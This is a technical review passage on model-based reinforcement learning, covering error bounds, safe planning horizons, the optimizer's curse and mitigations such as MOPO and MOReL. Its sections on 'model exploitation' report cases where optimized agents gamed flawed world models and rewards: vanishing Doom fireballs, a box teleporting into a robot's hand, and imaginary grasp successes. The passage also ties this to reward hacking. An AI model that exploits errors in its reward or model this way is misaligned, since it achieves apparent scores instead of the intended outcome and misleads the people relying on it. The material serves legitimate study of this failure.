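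This explains an awkward result that Janner and colleagues report. Without data from the new policy, the cautious estimate of ε′ is ε_m + 2ε_π. That is always larger than ε_π, so following the bound literally would mean never using the model. For a more realistic estimate, they measured how the error changed as a policy moved away from its data. The error rose with the size of the change, but more slowly for models with more training data. The case for using the model therefore depends on an observation about how neural networks generalize, which the theorem doesn't guarantee.

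The method works well in simulated walking tasks. On a four-legged robot called Ant, MBPO matched in 300,000 real steps what a leading method without a model achieved in 3 million. On the one-legged Hopper, the best schedule lengthened the rollouts from 1 step to 15 during training, though single-step rollouts kept much of the benefit. Rollouts of 200 steps gave worse policies, and at 500 steps the model was too inaccurate for effective learning. With short rollouts, Hopper's returns in the model closely matched its real returns, and across the tasks the model tended to underestimate the real returns.

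MBPO estimates rewards after the last simulated step with a critic, a second network that predicts the value of continuing from a state (*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, 2026). This shortens the chain of model errors, but the critic can also be wrong. If a manoeuvre loosens a shelf that falls ten minutes later, a 15-step rollout won't include the accident, and the critic can predict it only if it has learned from something similar.

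Later methods vary the length. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) sets each state's planning horizon according to the model error that accumulates around it, and *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) adapts MBPO's rollouts to where the model seems reliable. In the warehouse, rollouts would then be long in a familiar aisle and short near the ramp, provided that the model's reliability is estimated correctly.

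### Planning less far ahead with a poorer model

When a planner's model is inaccurate, a shorter horizon can lead to better behaviour, even if the planner could look further ahead. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, compare planning too far ahead with such a model to overfitting, in which a statistical model with too much freedom fits the noise in its data. If a planner considers only the next reward, the transition probabilities don't matter, and barring ties only one policy can be optimal. As the discount factor rises, more policies can be optimal under some set of transition probabilities, so errors in the estimated probabilities can mislead the planner in more ways.

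Jiang and colleagues prove a two-part bound on the loss from planning with a discount factor γ that is smaller than the true one, γ_eval. For rewards between 0 and 1, the first part is the difference between the two effective horizons, 1/(1−γ_eval) − 1/(1−γ). With γ_eval = 0.99 and γ = 0.9, this is 100 − 10 = 90. The second part comes from estimation error and has a factor of 2/(1−γ)², which falls from 20,000 to 200 when γ falls from 0.99 to 0.9.

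This bound is too loose to use for choosing a horizon when there is little data, so the experiments are better evidence. Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments with ten states, two actions and a true discount factor of 0.99, and estimated a model of each from 5 to 50 short runs. An intermediate planning horizon often gave the lowest loss, and the best horizon became longer as the amount of data increased. Lefebvre and Durand (2025) find in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability* that short horizons may help especially when the agent can't see the full state.

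These results don't show that a short horizon is safe, because they concern average reward and the random environments contained no rare disasters. A planner that gives little weight to distant predictions because they are unreliable also gives little weight to correct warnings of distant harm. At γ = 0.99, a fall 50 seconds ahead gets 61% of the weight of an immediate one, compared with 0.5% at γ = 0.9.

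Short plans are still common. *Dream-MPC* (Spieler and Behnke, 2026) plans only three steps ahead with a learned model and uses a learned value function for everything after that. It replans at every step, so the controller can also respond to what actually happened.

### Feedback and second-order losses

The distances in the table are for a robot that follows a fixed list of actions without observing its position. Suppose instead that it measures its sideways offset every second and steers back by 55% of it. If the offset grows by 5% per second without steering, the combined growth factor is 1.05 − 0.55 = 0.5. New errors of 1 mm per step then add up to at most 2 mm, however long the run, compared with 2.6 m after 100 steps without steering. *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) proves a value bound of this kind for deterministic dynamics, with a growth factor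 that depends on the policy as well as the model.

Feedback can also keep the loss from optimizing in a wrong model small. *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (Mania, Tu and Recht, 2019) studies a standard control problem in which the next state is a linear function of the current state and action, plus random noise. The cost at each step is quadratic, so it penalizes large deviations and strong actions disproportionately. The engineer estimates the linear function from data, computes the best controller as if the estimate were exact, and runs it forever.

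Mania and colleagues prove that if the estimate is off by at most ε, and ε is small enough, the extra average cost per step is at most a constant times ε². If ε becomes ten times smaller, this bound becomes a hundred times smaller. The bound doesn't grow with the horizon, whereas the simulation lemma's bound grows with the square of the horizon.

In a one-dimensional example, the next offset is the current offset plus the steering action plus noise, and the loss is the square of the offset plus the square of the action. The best controller steers back by 61.8% of the offset. If the model overestimates the effect of steering by 10%, the controller steers back by 59.1%, and the real average loss rises by only 0.14%. With a 1% error, it rises by 0.0014%.

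The reason is that the cost is flat at its minimum, like the bottom of a bowl. In one dimension, the formula that Mania and colleagues use is

J(K) − J(K*) = c · Σ(K) · (K − K*)²

In this formula, K is the strength of the steering response (no longer the growth factor), J(K) is its real average cost, K* is the best response, and c is a positive constant. A small model error shifts K by a proportional amount, and the formula squares that shift, so the loss is second order in the error. Σ(K) is the long-run variance of the real offset. It is finite only if the controller keeps the real system stable, so the result requires a small enough ε.

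Without this flatness, a small error can cause far more harm. In one case, an error of 0.001 made the optimizer choose the more dangerous of two routes.

The second-order result also doesn't extend to harm events. Suppose the robot hits a shelf whenever its offset exceeds five times the standard deviation it has under the best controller. If the noise is normally distributed, the long-run chance of a hit at any given step is about 5.7 in ten million with the best controller and about 7.9 in ten million with the controller from the model that is 10% wrong. That model error raises the average cost by 0.14% but the risk by 38%. A 1% model error raises the risk by about 3%, so the increase in risk shrinks roughly in proportion to the error, not to its square. The best controller balances offset against steering effort, and a slightly weaker response saves effort but lets the robot stray further.

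The condition on ε can also be strict. In the example, one theorem's explicit condition requires an error below 0.0009, although an error of 10% did almost no damage. Mania and colleagues also compare their controller, which treats the model as exact, with one designed to tolerate a range of possible models. The second controller's loss shrinks only in proportion to ε, but its guarantee holds for larger errors. Treating the model as exact therefore gives better results when the model is very good, but is riskier when the model is only decent.

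### Optimal controllers with almost no margin

How small ε must be depends on the system, and no single threshold works for all systems. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) proves this for linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) regulators, a widely used kind of controller with no guaranteed margin for model error.

The linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) setting is the same as before, except that the controller receives only noisy measurements of part of the state, such as position but not speed. It estimates the full state with a Kalman filter, which combines the model's prediction with each new measurement. A model error therefore affects both the state estimate and the choice of action.

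Doyle constructs a system with two state variables, one of which the controller can measure. The optimal controller assumes that the motor has strength 1, while the real strength is m. The system can be stable only if

1 − (d + f − 4)/(2df) < m < 1 + 1/(df)

The number f increases with the weight the designer puts on accuracy relative to effort, and d increases with the random disturbance the designer expects. With both settings at 1, a motor about 6% stronger than modelled makes the system unstable. With both at about 870, an excess of 0.1% is enough. *no gain margins lqg* (2017) works through the example with d = f = 10,000 and shows that an excess of one part in a million causes instability, although by the formula any excess above one part in 100 million would.

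Such an instability can be hard to notice. With an error of one part in a million, deviations double only about every 770 units of time, or 13 minutes if the unit is a second, so a test of a minute or two would probably look fine. If the controller had access to the full state, the same system would be stable for any motor strength of at least 0.04% of the modelled value.

The two results are compatible. Mania and colleagues prove that for a fixed system, including one with an LQG controller, the loss is second order in the error once the error is below some threshold. Doyle shows that this threshold can be arbitrarily close to zero, depending on the system and the designer's settings. An engineer who knows only that a parameter is accurate to 0.1% therefore can't tell whether the loss will be negligible or unlimited. Doyle concludes that designers have to test the margin of each design.

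The example also shows a drawback of optimizing harder. When the designer puts more weight on accuracy, f rises and the upper margin 1/(df) shrinks. The controller gets closer to the best performance possible under the model, but it depends more on the model being exactly right.

### Exponential errors in stable systems

A stable real system isn't enough to keep errors small. Simchowitz and colleagues show this for imitation, where a program learns a policy from an expert's recorded actions and can't experiment. The systems they study are stable both when nobody acts on them and when the expert controls them. For some of these systems, every method that produces a smooth policy with at most a fixed amount of random noise can have an error in use about 1.05^H times its error on the recordings, up to some ceiling, where H is the number of steps. The factor is about 130 for 100 steps and 17,000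 for 200.

This happens because a policy can stabilize one system and destabilize another. Suppose two robots respond to steering in opposite directions, and each robot's offset shrinks by 10% per step without steering. Each robot has an expert who steers it the right way, so that its offset shrinks by 60% per step. If the experts swap robots, the offset grows by 40% per step. In Simchowitz and colleagues' construction, the recordings don't contain enough information to tell the two systems apart, and no single policy of this kind can imitate both experts closely and keep both systems stable.

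In a simulation of one such system, doing nothing led to larger errors at first but eventually did better than every learned policy, because the system settled down by itself. The learned policies responded wrongly to what they observed, so those that carried out four or eight actions in a row before observing again did better than those that reacted at every step.

These results are about copying an expert, but a planner that optimizes in a world model faces the same danger when its data fit several possible systems. Simchowitz and colleagues also identify conditions that prevent the error from growing exponentially. If the expert keeps the system stable, recordings that cover a wide enough range of situations are sufficient. If the learned policy itself keeps the real system stable, its error in use is at most a fixed multiple of its error on the recordings, however long the run. A developer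 who knew the real dynamics could consider only such policies. With a learned model, the developer has to show that the policy stabilizes every system consistent with the data, and a low average prediction error doesn't establish that.

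## How optimization finds and uses a model's errors

A policy's score in the model is its real value plus the model's error in estimating that value. An optimizer picks the policy with the highest score, so it favors overestimated policies as well as good ones, and the score alone doesn't show how much of it is error. The optimizer favors overestimated policies even if it has no information about where the model is wrong.

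### The top score is too high on average

Suppose the warehouse's owners compare policies that all have a real value of 80, and the model's errors about them are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1 point. Each score is then an unbiased estimate, but the highest score tends to be too high. On average, it exceeds the real value by 1.5 points with 10 candidates, 3.2 with 1,000, and 4.9 with a million. The excess grows very slowly, roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of candidates. If the model's TV error is at most 0.001 everywhere, no score can be more than 9.0 points too high, and selection of this kind would need several billion billion candidates to produce an error that large.

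*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect in decision analysis, where people rank projects by estimated value and pick the top one. On average, the chosen project falls short of its estimate, even if the estimates are unbiased. The shortfall is smaller when the projects' true values differ. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives figures for three options. If all three are equally good, the expected shortfall is 0.85 standard deviations. If their true values are one standard deviation apart, it is 0.54, and the best option is chosen 73% of the time. At three standard deviations apart, it is only 0.07. The original paper gave 0.22 instead of 0.54 for the one-standard-deviation case, so the shortfall shrinks more slowly than it first seemed as the options move apart.

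When all the candidates are equally good, picking the most overestimated one doesn't result in a worse policy, only a wrong forecast. For harm events, a wrong forecast can be the whole problem. Suppose the owners test 1,000 policies in 3,000 real runs each, and every policy topples a pod in one run out of 500. On average, two or three policies will have no accidents. If the owners pick one of these and apply the rule of three, they will conclude that its risk is at most 0.1% per run, when it is really 0.2%.

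Smith and Winkler's remedy is hierarchical Bayesian analysis. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog at Columbia University, reports that another paper used the same method independently a year later. The method moves each estimate towards the average, and moves it further when the estimates are noisier. Suppose the policies' real values also vary, with a standard deviation of 1 point around 80. The best of 1,000 scores is then about 84.6 on average. Half of the excess over 80 is real and half is error, so the corrected estimate is 82.3. If the assumed spreads are right, this estimate is unbiased even for the top-scoring policy. But the owners have to know how large the model's errors are, and they usually don't for policies that go beyond the data.

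### Correlated and heavy-tailed errors

The figures for 10, 1,000 and a million candidates assume independent errors. In practice, similar policies visit similar states, so the model's forecasts for those policies have similar errors. If every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.99, the excess shrinks by a factor of 10, to 0.3 points for 1,000 candidates. The errors that all policies share still distort every forecast, but they don't affect which policy is chosen.

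Overlap between policies also makes the errors easier to find. Suppose a route has 100 junctions with two equally good options at each, and the model's error about the route is the sum of independent errors, one for each option taken. There are about 10³⁰ routes, and the largest error among them is about 5.6 standard deviations, compared with about 11.5 if the routes didn't overlap and their errors were all independent. But an optimizer that compares the two options at each junction finds the most overestimated route with just 200 estimates, whereas testing routes at random would take around 10³⁰ attempts. Gradient training has the same advantage because it adjusts each parameter in whichever direction raises the score, and part of that rise may be error.

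How the errors are distributed matters even more. Suppose that 999 of 1,000 policies are worth 80 and the model scores them all correctly, but it gives the remaining policy a score of 100 when its real value is 68. The standard deviation of the errors is again about 1 point.

| Candidates | Average excess, normal errors | Average excess, rare flaw | Average real value of the chosen policy, rare flaw |
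|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 79.9 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 20 | 72.4 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 32 | 68.0 |

An optimizer that searches ten candidates will probably miss the rare flaw, but one that searches a million is practically certain to find it, so the more thorough search leads to a worse policy. The model's error on the fast ramp policy is of this kind. A uniform model error of 0.001 would rule it out, but a small average error does not.

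### Almost every wrong model ranks some policies wrongly

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves a result that, unlike these, does not depend on how the errors are distributed. It uses the definition from the first section, under which a model is exploitable if one policy scores higher than another in the model but lower in reality.

The theorem excludes two cases. In one, all policies have the same value in the model or in reality, so there is no order to reverse. In the other, the model and reality rank all policies in the same order. In every other case, the model is exploitable if the set of available policies contains an **open set**. This means that the set includes a policy whose action probabilities we can adjust slightly, in any combination, without leaving the set. The set of all policies has this property, but a shortlist of three policies doesn't.

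The proof compares gradients. A policy's value changes smoothly with its action probabilities, so at each policy the real value rises fastest in one direction and the predicted value in another. Suppose that taking the first corner at full speed one percentage point more often adds 0.10 to the robot's value, both in the model and in reality. At the second corner, the same change adds 0.10 in reality but 0.11 in the model. If the robot takes the second corner at full speed 1 percentage point more often and the first corner 1.05 points less often, the predicted value rises by 0.005 while the real value falls by 0.005, so the old and new policies are a reversed pair.

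A similar trade-off exists wherever the two gradients point in different directions. It is absent only if they point in the same direction at every policy in the open set where neither is zero. The value is a ratio of two polynomials in the action probabilities, and a relation between two such functions that holds throughout a small region holds everywhere. All policies would then have the same order by value in the model as in reality, which is one of the excluded cases.

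Limiting the search to good policies doesn't help. The theorem also covers the set of all policies whose value is within some fixed amount of the best, however small that amount, and the set of almost deterministic policies.

The paper also connects model exploitation to **reward hacking**, in which an agent scores well on a flawed reward function but badly on the intended one. If a model ranks two policies wrongly, there is always a flawed reward function that ranks the same two policies wrongly in the real environment. The converse is false, because a wrong world model can't mislead an agent whose reward depends only on its action and not on where it is, though a wrong reward function still can.

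For finite sets of policies, the results are less clear. An earlier theorem shows that, apart from a degenerate case, there is always a flawed reward function that never reverses the order of two policies, although it may treat unequal policies as equal. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* gives a counterexample to the equivalent claim for world models. In a warehouse version, each run starts in one of two areas with equal probability, and the robot earns 1 per step for driving fast in the first area or slowly in the second. One policy always drives at the right speed, one always drives at the wrong speed, and one always drives fast. Whatever the transition probabilities are, the first policy earns the maximum, the second earns nothing, and the third earns something in between.

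This example shows that the theorem about rewards doesn't carry over, but not that exploitation is unavoidable on a shortlist. All models of this task rank the three policies in the same order, so none is exploitable, however inaccurate.

A shortlist can be safe from reversals if the real values of its policies differ enough. The simulation lemma limits the error in a model's estimate of each policy's value, so the model can't reverse two policies whose real values differ by at least twice that limit. For example, the cautious policy is worth 80 and the fast one 40, so any model with a uniform error of at most 0.0025 ranks them correctly.

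### The safe horizon

A model that reverses two policies by 0.005 points out of 100 is exploitable, but nobody would care. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* therefore introduces a tolerance, ε. A model is **ε-exploitable** if there are two policies for which reality prefers one by more than ε and the model prefers the other by more than ε. For rewards between 0 and 1 and a uniform model error of δ, this can't happen if the effective horizon is at most

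H(ε, δ) = [ (1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ) ] / 2

which the paper calls the safe horizon.

The proof is short. Suppose a reversal by more than ε exists. The real preference and the model's opposite preference then add up to more than 2ε. That total is also the sum of two value gaps, because the model has to overestimate one policy, underestimate the other, or both. The tight simulation lemma limits each gap to

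B = h − h / (1 + (h − 1)δ)

where h is the effective horizon. So 2ε must be less than 2B, and a reversal by more than ε is impossible once B is at most ε. Setting B equal to ε and solving for h gives the safe horizon.

For the warehouse robot, h is 100 and δ is 0.001, so B is 100 − 100/1.099, or about 9.0, which matches the simulation lemma's result for the value gap. The safe horizon is therefore the same bound, solved for the horizon at a given tolerance instead of for the error at a given horizon. The table shows how far ahead a planner can look.

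| Model error δ | Safe horizon for ε = 0.1 | For ε = 1 | For ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 11 | 33 | 106 |
| 0.0001 | 32 | 101 | 322 |
| 0.00001 | 101 | 317 | 1,006 |

The paper also gives a simpler rule, under which any effective horizon below √(ε/δ) is safe. To look ten times further ahead with the same tolerance, developers need a model about a hundred times more accurate.

### Why exploitable need not mean dangerous

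The limit of 9.0 is tight, and the paper proves this with a small leak like the one in the simulation lemma's worst case. Suppose a robot can take either of two routes. In the model, the first is safe and the second topples a pod with probability 0.001 per second, but in reality the risks are swapped. The safe route has a value of 100 and the risky one about 91.0. The optimizer picks the first route because it is safe in the model, so the robot eventually topples the pod, and the policy's real value is 9.0 points lower than if it had taken the second.

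That reversal is dangerous and the one with the two corners is trivial, but both make the model exploitable. According to the paper, small, rare reversals are unlikely to matter for safety. The theorem is best read as a reason not to expect a learned model to rank every pair of policies correctly. The harm from wrong rankings depends on their size and on what the reward leaves out.

A model can also be dangerous even when it ranks policies in the right order. In the first section's example of the safer ramp, the model ranked the fast and cautious policies correctly but gave the fast policy's accidents a probability of zero.

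ε also doesn't limit the loss from choosing the wrong policy, because an optimizer picks the policy with the top score, however small its lead. In the earlier example of two routes, the model scored the chosen route only slightly higher, but choosing it lost 16.5 points. This isn't a reversal by more than 9.0 in both worlds, because the lead in the model was too small. The correct limit on the loss is still twice B.

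### An agent that put out the fireballs

The term "model exploitation" became established only after Ha and Schmidhuber's experiment in *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018). They trained an agent entirely inside a learned model of a scene from the video game Doom. In the real game, monsters across a room shoot fireballs that the agent has to dodge. The agent scores one point for each time step it survives, up to 2,100.

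Ha and Schmidhuber first recorded 10,000 games in which the agent moved at random. One network learned to compress each image into a short code, and a second learned to predict the next code and whether the agent would die. The agent was a simple controller that used the current code and the second network's memory to choose its moves. An evolutionary algorithm then searched for the controller that survived longest in the game predicted by the second network.

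In early experiments, the agent found a way of moving that stopped the model's monsters from shooting in some runs. When a fireball began to form, the agent's movements made it vanish. These movements do not have this effect in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber point out that the controller could see the model's internal memory, which made it easier to find moves that manipulated the model. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) also describes this case.

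Ha and Schmidhuber raised the model's **temperature**, which controls how random its predictions are, to make such tricks harder to find. They trained an agent at each temperature and tested it in the real game.

| Temperature | Score in the model | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

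An agent that moved at random scored 210 in the real game, and the best earlier entry on the public leaderboard scored 820. At low temperatures, the trained agent had an almost perfect score in the model but scored slightly lower than the random agent in the real game. At a temperature of 1.15, it beat the best earlier leaderboard entry, although its scores varied a lot between games, with a standard deviation of 556.

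The vanishing fireballs are probably better evidence of exploitation than the row for 0.10, because they depended on how the agent moved. Ha and Schmidhuber's longer account, *World Models* (2018), explains that the monsters at 0.10 never shoot, whatever the agent does. The model is so wrong at this temperature that almost any policy would get a high score in it, so the agent had no need to search for a flaw.

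A higher temperature makes a trick less reliable because the trick has to work under many random variations. It also makes the model's game harder than the real one, which is why the agent trained at 1.15 did better in the real game than in the model. If the temperature is too high, the agent can't learn anything. *World Models* treats temperature as a setting to tune, and the table shows that 1.15 is the best value only because it includes scores from the real game. Developers who couldn't safely test bad policies in reality would have to choose the temperature some other way.

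### A box that teleports into the hand

Exploitation also occurs in much larger and more recent models. In *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL*, Amigo, Khorrambakht and colleagues (2026) trained a humanoid robot to grasp a box by its soft handle and lift it off a table. They first trained a video model with 1.4 billion parameters on 16.5 hours of recordings they had made of a real robot moving around and handling objects. They then trained a policy from scratch inside this model, without demonstrations.

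The policy found at least two ways to get reward without grasping the box. In one, the robot moved its hand into a lifting pose, and the box teleported into its grip. In the other, the hand stayed at a distance and pulled the box towards itself with what Amigo and colleagues call an "invisible force". An ordinary test on recorded data is unlikely to reveal these errors, because few recordings would include a lifting motion with an empty hand. Optimizing for reward soon leads the policy to try one.

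Amigo and colleagues ran the exploiting policy on the real robot, recorded what happened, and trained the model further on the enlarged dataset. They did this seven times, collecting between 0.19 and 1.00 hours of new data in each round and 4.4 hours in total. This closely resembles Ross and Bagnell's method, in which each new policy helps collect the data for the next model. In the examples they present, Amigo and colleagues' retrained model no longer showed the box teleporting or moving by itself.

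The final policy worked on the real robot in 8 of 10 attempts. The same approach succeeded in 9 of 10 attempts at pushing a T-shaped object into position with a robot arm, and in 90% of attempts at pushing a cube into a goal with a four-legged robot. These results are evidence that policies trained in a learned model can work in reality. However, 8 successes in only 10 attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere between 44% and 97%, and a policy that simply imitated human demonstrations succeeded in 7 of 10.

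The optimizer made a large difference too. Amigo and colleagues trained a policy with PPO, a widely used training method, in the same humanoid model with the same rewards, and it succeeded only once in 10 attempts. The final scores don't show whether the policy exploited errors that the repairs had missed or just learned badly.

Amigo and colleagues say their method trains robots without the danger of damaging hardware. Training inside the model does avoid that danger, but each repair to the model required them to run the real robot with a policy they knew was exploiting the model's errors. In this case the humanoid grasped at empty air, which does little damage.

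### Robot policies trained in video models

Several groups now use video models to improve vision-language-action policies, which are large neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Such a policy first learns from human demonstrations, then trains further in the video model, where a second network uses the predicted images to classify each attempt as a success or failure.

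This set-up can reward imaginary successes. Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *WoVR*, show a case in which the video model predicts a successful grasp, while the same actions fail in reality. Training on such predictions strengthens the actions that led to the false success. Jiang, Zhou and colleagues make three changes to prevent this:

- Their video model always receives the first image of the run along with the latest ones, so that the scene drifts less.
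- Some of the practice runs start shortly before the difficult part of the task, often from states where the current policy fails. The model then has fewer steps in which to accumulate errors.
- After a first round of training, they collect new data with the improved policy and train the video model on them.

They tested the method on LIBERO, a set of manipulation tasks in which a physics simulator stands in for the real world. Each method could use 2,500 simulator runs per group of tasks. The starting policies were trained on one demonstration per task.

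| Method | Average success | Success on long tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 40.5% | 13.8% |
| Training in the simulator only | 44.6% | 14.6% |
| WMPO, an earlier video-model method | 50.9% | 13.8% |
| WoVR | 69.5% | 35.8% |

The earlier method improved the average but brought no gain on long tasks, as we would expect if errors build up over time. On a real Franka robot arm, WoVR raised the success rate over three tasks from 51.1% to 80.0%, with 30 trials per task, a gain far too large to be chance. On the AgileX Piper, a less precise arm, the rate rose from 15.5% to 28.9%. An imperfect video model can therefore still improve a policy a great deal.

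In *HaWMPO*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) try to detect false predictions while the policy is being trained. They train a network to give every eight-frame clip a hallucination score H between 0 and 1, based on how far earlier predictions differed from real recordings. They then multiply the clip's reward by 1 − αH, where α sets the penalty's strength.

The detector seems to work well. In a test on 50 clips, 18 of which people had labelled as hallucinated, it scored a random hallucinated clip higher than a random accurate one about 94% of the time. Using a standard measure of image quality to identify the hallucinated clip worked only 31% of the time, which is worse than guessing. In this small sample, the hallucinated clips tended to look better than the accurate ones, so someone who checks a world model by looking for blurry images could easily miss its worst errors.

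The effect on the trained policies is less clear. On three groups of LIBERO tasks, the average success rate rose from 48.7% to 63.7%. Chen and colleagues' own version of WoVR, which left out the second round of data collection, reached 60.9%. With a penalty of α = 0.3, the detector improved the final result by 8.0 percentage points in one group and 2.6 in another, but lowered it by 2.4 in the third. With a stronger penalty, α = 1, it improved the result in the third group by 2.2 points. On a real humanoid robot, the policy succeeded in 32 of 40 trials, compared with 27 for the starting policy, a difference that could easily be luck.

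Under this formula, a weak penalty may not be enough. With α = 0.3, an imaginary success keeps at least 70% of its reward, even if the detector gives it the maximum score of 1. Training then favors a real success over an imaginary one, but still favors an imaginary success over a real failure. On a task where the policy rarely succeeds, the alternative to an imaginary success is often a real failure. With α = 1, a clip with a score of 1 earns no reward.

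*WoVR+* (2026), a follow-up to WoVR, criticizes existing methods for ignoring the video model's reliability or dealing with only one of its problems at a time. The results so far support that criticism, since neither a better model nor a penalty alone has been enough on every task.

### Small gaps between predicted and real returns

Some optimized policies show hardly any sign of exploiting model errors. Spieler and Behnke checked their planner, Dream-MPC, for exploitation by comparing the return the model predicted with the return the agent got. They tested a version built on Dreamer, which plans 15 steps ahead, on Acrobot Swingup, a task in which the agent has to swing a two-part pendulum upright. The differences were small over three training runs with ten test episodes each.

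Spieler and Behnke suggest two reasons: the planner looks only a short way ahead, and replanning lets it correct for errors. A third may be that it does little searching. Dream-MPC improves five candidate plans with one gradient step each, while the standard planner it replaces in their main experiments samples 512 plans in each of six rounds. If the errors were independent and normal, the best of five scores would be too high by 1.2 standard deviations on average, and the best of 512 by 3.0. Giving Dream-MPC more gradient steps or a longer horizon sometimes reduced performance, which Spieler and Behnke think may be due to errors in the model.

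The comparison covers only one task, and Spieler and Behnke note that their models may be less accurate elsewhere. They also examined Dog Run, in which a simulated dog with 38 controls must run. For planners based on TD-MPC2, another world-model method, the predicted values were too high early in training and too low at the end. In a related system with more accurate values, the episodes with the lowest returns tended to have the largest errors in predicted value. Five separately trained value networks also disagreed more in those episodes, with a rank correlation of −0.80 between disagreement and return, so the disagreement gave some warning of the errors.

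### What the experiments measured

A small model error and a good outcome are different findings, and most of these studies tested them separately.

| Study | Evidence about the model's error | Evidence about the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Ha and Schmidhuber | Score in the model compared with score in the game | Survival time over 100 games |
| Amigo and colleagues | Image error on 64 held-out recordings | 10 trials per task on real robots |
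| Jiang, Zhou and colleagues | Image and video error on 200 held-out recordings | Simulated tasks, and 30 trials per task on real robots |
| Chen and colleagues | Accuracy of the hallucination detector on 50 clips | Simulated tasks, and 20 trials per task on a real robot |
| Spieler and Behnke | Predicted return compared with actual return on one task | Scores on simulated tasks |

Ha and Schmidhuber, and Spieler and Behnke, measured something close to the value gap, but not the one-step error that would explain it. The two studies with held-out recordings measured prediction error, but in units that none of the bounds use. Amigo and colleagues report an image error of 0.295 for their large model and 0.425 for a smaller one, on a scale designed to match how different two images look to people. Policies trained with the smaller model alone failed every attempt on the real robots, so the measure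 is informative. But nobody can convert 0.295 into a total variation distance, and the recordings don't come from a policy that exploits the model's errors.

These experiments can't show whether a TV error of 0.001 limits exploitation in practice, because none of them establishes that its model is anywhere near that accurate. Jiang, Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that they have no bound on how far their policy falls short of the best one in reality.

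The outcomes also measure success rather than harm. A failed attempt to lift a box counts the same whether the robot missed the handle or knocked the box onto someone's foot. Even if the Franka arm had caused no accidents in its 90 trials with WoVR, an accident rate of about 3% would still be consistent with that record, by the rule of three.

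## Restricting the policy and repairing the model

The box that teleported into the humanoid's hand came from a part of the world model that the recordings hardly covered. Developers can keep the optimized policy away from such parts of the model, which lowers performance, or find and correct them, which usually requires real trials.

### Charging for uncertainty

In offline reinforcement learning, developers have a fixed log and can't collect more data. For this setting, Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, subtract a penalty from the reward wherever the model may be wrong:

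r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ · u(s, a)

Here u(s, a) estimates the model's error for that state and action, and λ is the price per unit of error. The guarantee assumes that u is never below the true error. For TV error and rewards between 0 and 1, the price is λ = γ/(1−γ), or 99 for the warehouse robot. By the simulation lemma's proof, that is the most that one unit of TV error can cost per visit. If U(π) is the sum of u over the policy's discounted visits in the model, the exact formula for the value gap gives

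V(π) ≥ V̂(π) − λ · U(π)

The right-hand side is the policy's score under the penalized reward. Every policy, including the one an optimizer picks, therefore has a real value at least as high as its penalized score.

Two more steps limit the loss. Let π̂ be the policy with the highest penalized score, and π′ any other policy. The real value of π̂ is at least its own penalized score, which is at least the penalized score of π′. That score is V̂(π′) − λU(π′), and V̂(π′) is at most λU(π′) below V(π′). So

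V(π̂) ≥ V(π′) − 2λ · U(π′)

The chosen policy does nearly as well as any policy whose path in the model stays where u is small. This bound has no coverage coefficient for the chosen policy, unlike Ross and Bagnell's bound for fitting a model once, and the developers needed no new data to remove that coefficient.

On the ramp, suppose u is 1 for a full-speed descent and 0 everywhere else. The log contains no full-speed descent, so without other knowledge only u = 1 is certain to cover the error there. The penalty lowers the fast policy's score from 100 to about −52, while the cautious policy still scores 80, so the optimizer picks the cautious one. It would make the same choice if the ramp were safe, and the robot would then score 20 points less than it could have.

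### A state with no exit

Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020), in *MOReL*, use a cut-off instead of a penalty. They call a state-action pair "known" if they can guarantee that the model's TV error there is at most α. In their model, any unknown pair sends the agent to an extra state called HALT, which it never leaves and where it earns the lowest possible reward. Kearns and Singh replaced unknown states in much the same way, but they also computed a policy for reaching those states, whereas Kidambi and colleagues want the agent to avoid them.

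The cut-off makes the simulation lemma usable again. Imagine a second warehouse that works like the real one, except that unknown actions lead to HALT. No policy can earn more there than in the real warehouse. The model matches this second warehouse to within α everywhere, because unknown actions lead to HALT in both. With rewards between 0 and 1, and 0 in HALT,

V(π) ≥ V_H(π) − γα/(1−γ)²

where V_H is the policy's score in the model with HALT. For α = 0.001, the subtraction is the familiar 9.9 points.

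The same argument covers harm events. The real probability of toppling a pod within T steps is at most the model's probability of toppling one or reaching HALT, plus 1 − (1−α)^T. Pessimism solves the problem of missing data, but small errors in the known region still add up. With α = 0.001, a policy that never topples a pod or reaches HALT in the model could still have a 63% chance of toppling a real one within 1,000 steps.

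How many points this protection can lose depends on how soon a good policy would need an unknown action. If the best policy first needs one at step 50, avoiding it can lose up to 0.99⁵⁰ × 100, or about 60 points. If it first needs one at step 500, the loss is below 1 point. Kidambi and colleagues prove that no method that learns only from the log can do much better in the worst case.

Yu and colleagues see an advantage in their softer penalty because it lets a policy take a few risky steps and then return to familiar states. Hard cut-offs are still used, however. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ends simulated runs in the same kind of absorbing state, with a reward of 0.

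### From the theorem to an ensemble

Neither team can compute the model's true error, so both estimate it with an **ensemble**, a set of networks trained separately on the same log. Each of Yu and colleagues' networks predicts a next state and a spread around it, and u is the largest predicted spread. They acknowledge that this estimator "lacks theoretical guarantees", and they tune λ by hand. Kidambi and colleagues use four networks and treat an action as known if no two predictions of its result differ by more than a chosen threshold.

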